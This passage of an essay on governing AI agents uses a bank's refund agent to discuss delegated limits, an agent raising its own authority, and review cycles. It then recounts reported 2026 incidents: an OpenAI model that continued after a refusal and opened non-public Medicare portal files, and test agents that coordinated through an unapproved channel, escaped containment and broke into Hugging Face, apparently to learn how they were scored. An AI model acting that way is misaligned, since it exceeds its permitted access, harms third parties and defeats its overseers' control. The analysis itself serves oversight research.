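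Narrowing a limit should be easier than widening it, because an unnecessary suspension delays some refunds, while an unwise increase costs money until someone notices. Retiring an agent takes more work than switching off a screen, because an unused agent and any sub-agents it created may still have valid credentials.

The committee may want to let the head of complaints write some rules herself. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, which presents AgenticRei, suggests letting a lower authority extend a higher one's rules but not override them. She could then require a review of refunds to new accounts, but could not permit a €500 payment. The paper treats this as an open problem. One difficulty is that a new rule can leave the €200 limit unchanged and still permit payments the committee never considered, for example by counting every disputed fee on a joint account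 as an error.

### Why an agent should not raise its own limit

Much software already adjusts its own settings. *When the Governor Is Autonomous*, an Architecting Autonomy essay on who may govern such systems, gives the example of cloud services that add capacity when demand rises. Nobody objects, because people have set narrow boundaries. The bank's committee could similarly decide that the agent's limit falls to €100 whenever more than 2% of sampled refunds are wrong, and returns to €200 when the rate recovers. The limit would move without a meeting, but only within a range the committee chose. The agent would extend its own authority if it could raise the limit above €200 or rewrite the rule.

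A limit does not restrain an agent that can raise it. The same model that misread the foreign-exchange fee would also be judging whether its refunds were good enough to justify a higher limit. Ghanem observes that checking work against a specification cannot reveal an error in the specification itself. If the agent redefined "confirmed error" to include any fee a customer disputes, its later refunds would all comply.

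The essay focuses more on a gradual route, in which the system proposes changes and a person signs them. Suppose the agent reports that the reviewer approved all 60 refunds between €200 and €250 that it sent her last month, and proposes a limit of €250. If she had 24 seconds for each, her approvals are weak evidence that the refunds were correct. The essay argues that a person who accepts every such suggestion unchanged is only ratifying the system's judgment. The committee could guard against this by having someone check a sample of the 60 refunds against the price list before it votes.

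Human involvement can also decline even when the agent proposes no changes. If staff write a rule each time they resolve a case the agent escalated, fewer cases reach them, until the agent handles everything under rules that people approved one at a time.

A second system could evaluate the agent's proposals, but somebody would have to authorise that system too. The essay finds no clean end to this regress. At the bank, the regress ends with a board that the law already recognises. The board may judge badly, but shareholders can replace it and regulators can question it.

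### How a pilot acquires powers nobody approved

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* counts authority creep among the "dominant failure modes in practice," based on an example of payment agents at financial firms. The example comes from *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, an article by Saxena, an employee of the Responsible AI Institute.

In Saxena's account, the agents began by flagging anomalies and waiting for a person to act. Firms relaxed the confirmation step because the agents were reliable, raised the thresholds because the business case was clear, and connected the agents to more software because someone had approved a new use. Eighteen months later, the firms had a high-risk system under rules meant for a small trial. Saxena concludes that no one had made a bad decision, and that no one had decided on the overall change.

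Saxena's article is weaker evidence than the citation suggests. It describes patterns from a year of conversations with banks and payment networks, but names none of them and gives no figures for the number of firms or the size of losses. It also recommends the institute's own risk classification tool as the remedy. The article is reasonable evidence that people in the industry recognise the problem, but it cannot show that authority creep is a dominant failure.

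The mechanism is plausible all the same, because it requires no carelessness. Suppose the committee lets the head of complaints raise the agent's limit by up to 25% at a time. After four increases, the limit is

€200 × 1.25⁴ ≈ €488.

She had the authority to make each increase, but the committee never considered whether the limit should more than double. Saxena's claim that nobody made the decision is true only of the total increase.

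AgenticRei's record of policy versions would show four properly authorised increases, so it would not reveal the creep. To detect it, the bank would have to compare each proposed limit with the €200 the committee last approved, not with the previous figure. It would also have to consider changes that don't appear in the limit, such as access to new data.

According to *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, American bank supervisors' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, but holds each institution responsible for governing what the guidance leaves out. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, JPMorgan Chase asked for concrete descriptions of good practice that are not too prescriptive about technology. It added that some controls may depend on what third parties can provide.

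### A review cycle for the €200 limit

A review cycle for the complaints agent could have these steps:

1. The committee approves the €200 limit for six months and records its reasons, the evidence it saw and the purpose of the refunds. If nobody renews the approval, the agent goes back to making recommendations.
2. Each month, staff who don't manage the agent check a random sample of refunds and refusals against customers' contracts. They also count exceptions and successful appeals.
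3. Certain changes trigger an early review. Saxena's tool reclassifies an agent when its power to act, its tools or its access to data materially change. The bank could add supplier updates, since Saxena warns that these may alter an agent's behaviour without the customer's knowledge.
4. Before each renewal, a manager suspends the agent without warning and times how long payments continue.
5. The committee renews, narrows or widens the limit, or retires the agent, and saves the decision as a new version next to the old one.

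The suspension test has a precedent in British finance. The Trust Graph's *Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control*, an essay on agent governance, cites the Financial Conduct Authority's operational resilience rules. Under these rules, firms set the longest disruption they can tolerate and test whether they can stay within it. The bank could likewise set a maximum time for stopping payments and treat a failed test as a reason not to renew.

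The sample is better evidence for renewing the agent's authority than for expanding it. If staff check 300 randomly chosen refunds and find no mistakes, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. But none of those refunds exceeded €200, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones, which may involve older or more complicated disputes. Before raising the limit to €500, the committee could have the agent recommend larger refunds for a few months while people decide them independently.

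Expiry dates also have a drawback. A committee that must renew fifty limits every six months may approve them all in one meeting. Renewing low-risk limits less often would leave more time to review the higher-risk ones.

### Whose rules the software enforces

A customer could question the committee's right to make the rules, since they affect her and nobody consulted her. Improving the software does not address this legitimacy objection.

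Suppose the committee decides that the agent may refund wrong fees only if the customer complains within 30 days. The committee has the right to set the agent's limits, the credential is valid and the runtime check works. A customer who finds a wrong fee on day 31 still gets no refund. An architecture that connects every action to its owner's decision will carry out that decision whether or not it is fair.

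Strict enforcement may make her position worse. A clerk might have waived the deadline for a customer who had been in hospital, but the software won't unless someone programmed that exception. She could move to another bank, although that wouldn't recover the fee. People who depend on a public benefits office can't go elsewhere, and the Dutch families whom an automated system flagged as suspected fraudsters had no say in its design. Names and signatures on a policy can also make it look more legitimate than it is, because an organization's right to decide what its own software does is different from the right to decide what happens to other people.

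*Enforceable Authority Without Legitimate Control* makes a related complaint. It argues that firms have built good tools for authorising agents but few for correcting them, and sets four conditions for legitimate control:

- The organisation can change or halt the agent within a specified time of a warning.
- It can reconstruct which part of the system caused an action.
- It has fixed a remedy in advance, in proportion to the possible harm.
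- A named organisation is responsible and has the power to use these controls.

The remedy would help the customer most directly, but none of the four conditions gives her a say in the rule. The bank could meet all four and still keep its 30-day deadline, so the legitimacy objection goes further than the essay does.

The best reply is that people can contest an explicit, logged limit. If fifty clerks each apply their own unwritten deadline, a refused customer cannot know that someone else got a refund on day 45. Clerks' discretion can also conceal favouritism or discrimination. Once the committee writes "30 days" into a policy, a journalist can quote it, a regulator can test it against the duty to treat customers fairly, and a court can consider whether it is lawful. The log can show how many customers lost money because of the deadline, and the register can show who adopted it.

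This is persuasive, but a record on the bank's own servers lets only auditors contest the rule. For customers to contest it, the bank would have to publish the deadline, state it in each refusal and send appeals to someone with the power to pay. Shi and DiFranzo found that public documents about agents rarely describe such arrangements.

For a private bank's refunds, a published rule and a real appeal are probably enough. A public agency must do more, because people cannot leave it and it acts in their name. Green's proposal that agencies justify such systems and submit them for democratic approval suits a public agency better than a more detailed log would.

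### An OpenAI agent in an Australian health portal

In both of the following cases, the people affected were not even customers of the company whose agents caused the harm.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model opened non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website run by Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had given the model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

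The model also had contact with the websites of three other Australian agencies. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said these interactions appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But a later timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, describes a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the agencies, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before the model turned to the portal.

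The same documents show how long the news took to travel:

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

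OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed the notice to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. Using the wrong address delayed the notice by about a day and a half, far less than the four weeks OpenAI waited before sending it.

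The email was also wrong about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. By the end of September, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed credentials. An agency that had relied on the earlier account might not have changed its passwords.

OpenAI conceded in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, that the access was unauthorised and that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI added network restrictions and monitoring, and offered the agencies technical help.

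Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences and that its agent broke no current law. The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not show that the access was lawful.

### OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing its models' past activity after a larger incident in July, when its agents left a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

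OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep about 1,200 of them apart, but they passed more than 70,000 messages and files to one another through an unapproved channel. About 700 took part in the break-in. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. As a remedy, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

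### What a rule or a design could have changed

The five authority questions produce similar answers in the two cases.

| Question | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who may permit this kind of action? | Services Australia, which had not | Hugging Face, which had not |
| Within what limits? | The portal refused access to non-public files | OpenAI confined the agents to a test environment |
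| Who can stop it? | OpenAI or Services Australia, but neither knew | OpenAI, which identified its agents a week after the attack ended |
| Who can change the limits? | Services Australia for its files, OpenAI for the task | OpenAI for the test, Hugging Face for its own systems |
| Who answers afterwards? | OpenAI, which apologised and changed its safeguards | OpenAI, which published a report and paused some training |

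Authority over the break-ins was clear. The systems' owners had the right to permit access, and nobody at OpenAI could have granted it for them. Effective control failed in both cases because the people entitled to stop the agents did not know what the agents were doing.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have learned of the incident sooner, by mid-August, if a rule had required OpenAI to report it within three days of recording it. The rule would not have affected the first 54 days, when nobody had noticed anything. The public might still not have been told, since a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publicise the breach without the other's consent.

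Australia intends to introduce such a rule. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies will have to tell the government immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting requirements and set no start date. The government also plans a safety regulator and is considering an offence of failing to prevent harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says this could apply to a developer that did not take reasonable measures to stop a model's harmful actions. Such an offence would give developers a reason to invest in preventing harm as well as reporting it promptly.

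To limit the access by design, OpenAI needed a control that could detect when the model went from reading public statistics to opening private files, and stop the run. A list of permitted websites would not have been enough, because the task gave the model a legitimate reason to visit the portal. Better security at the portal, an ageing system, would have helped regardless of what OpenAI did. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that departments must now urgently review their outdated systems.

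The model's tendency to continue after a refusal depends on how developers train and test it. A reporting rule does not address that tendency, and a barrier only contains its consequences.

A duty to notify the victim would have achieved little, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. A rule requiring a named person to watch the test and halt it if necessary would have been more useful, provided that person could see the agents' traffic. The design of the test offered more opportunities to intervene. Software that monitored all 1,200 agents together might have stopped the test when they started exchanging messages, while a check on each agent separately could easily have missed the coordination.

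But OpenAI had already designed a test environment to contain the agents, and they got out. No rule can guarantee that the next environment will hold, and engineers cannot rule out every weakness beforehand. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a dangerous test is worth running. OpenAI could make that decision alone, although Hugging Face bore part of the risk. An outside evaluator with the power to refuse a test would give third parties like Hugging Face some protection, even if they never learned that anyone had considered the risk to them.
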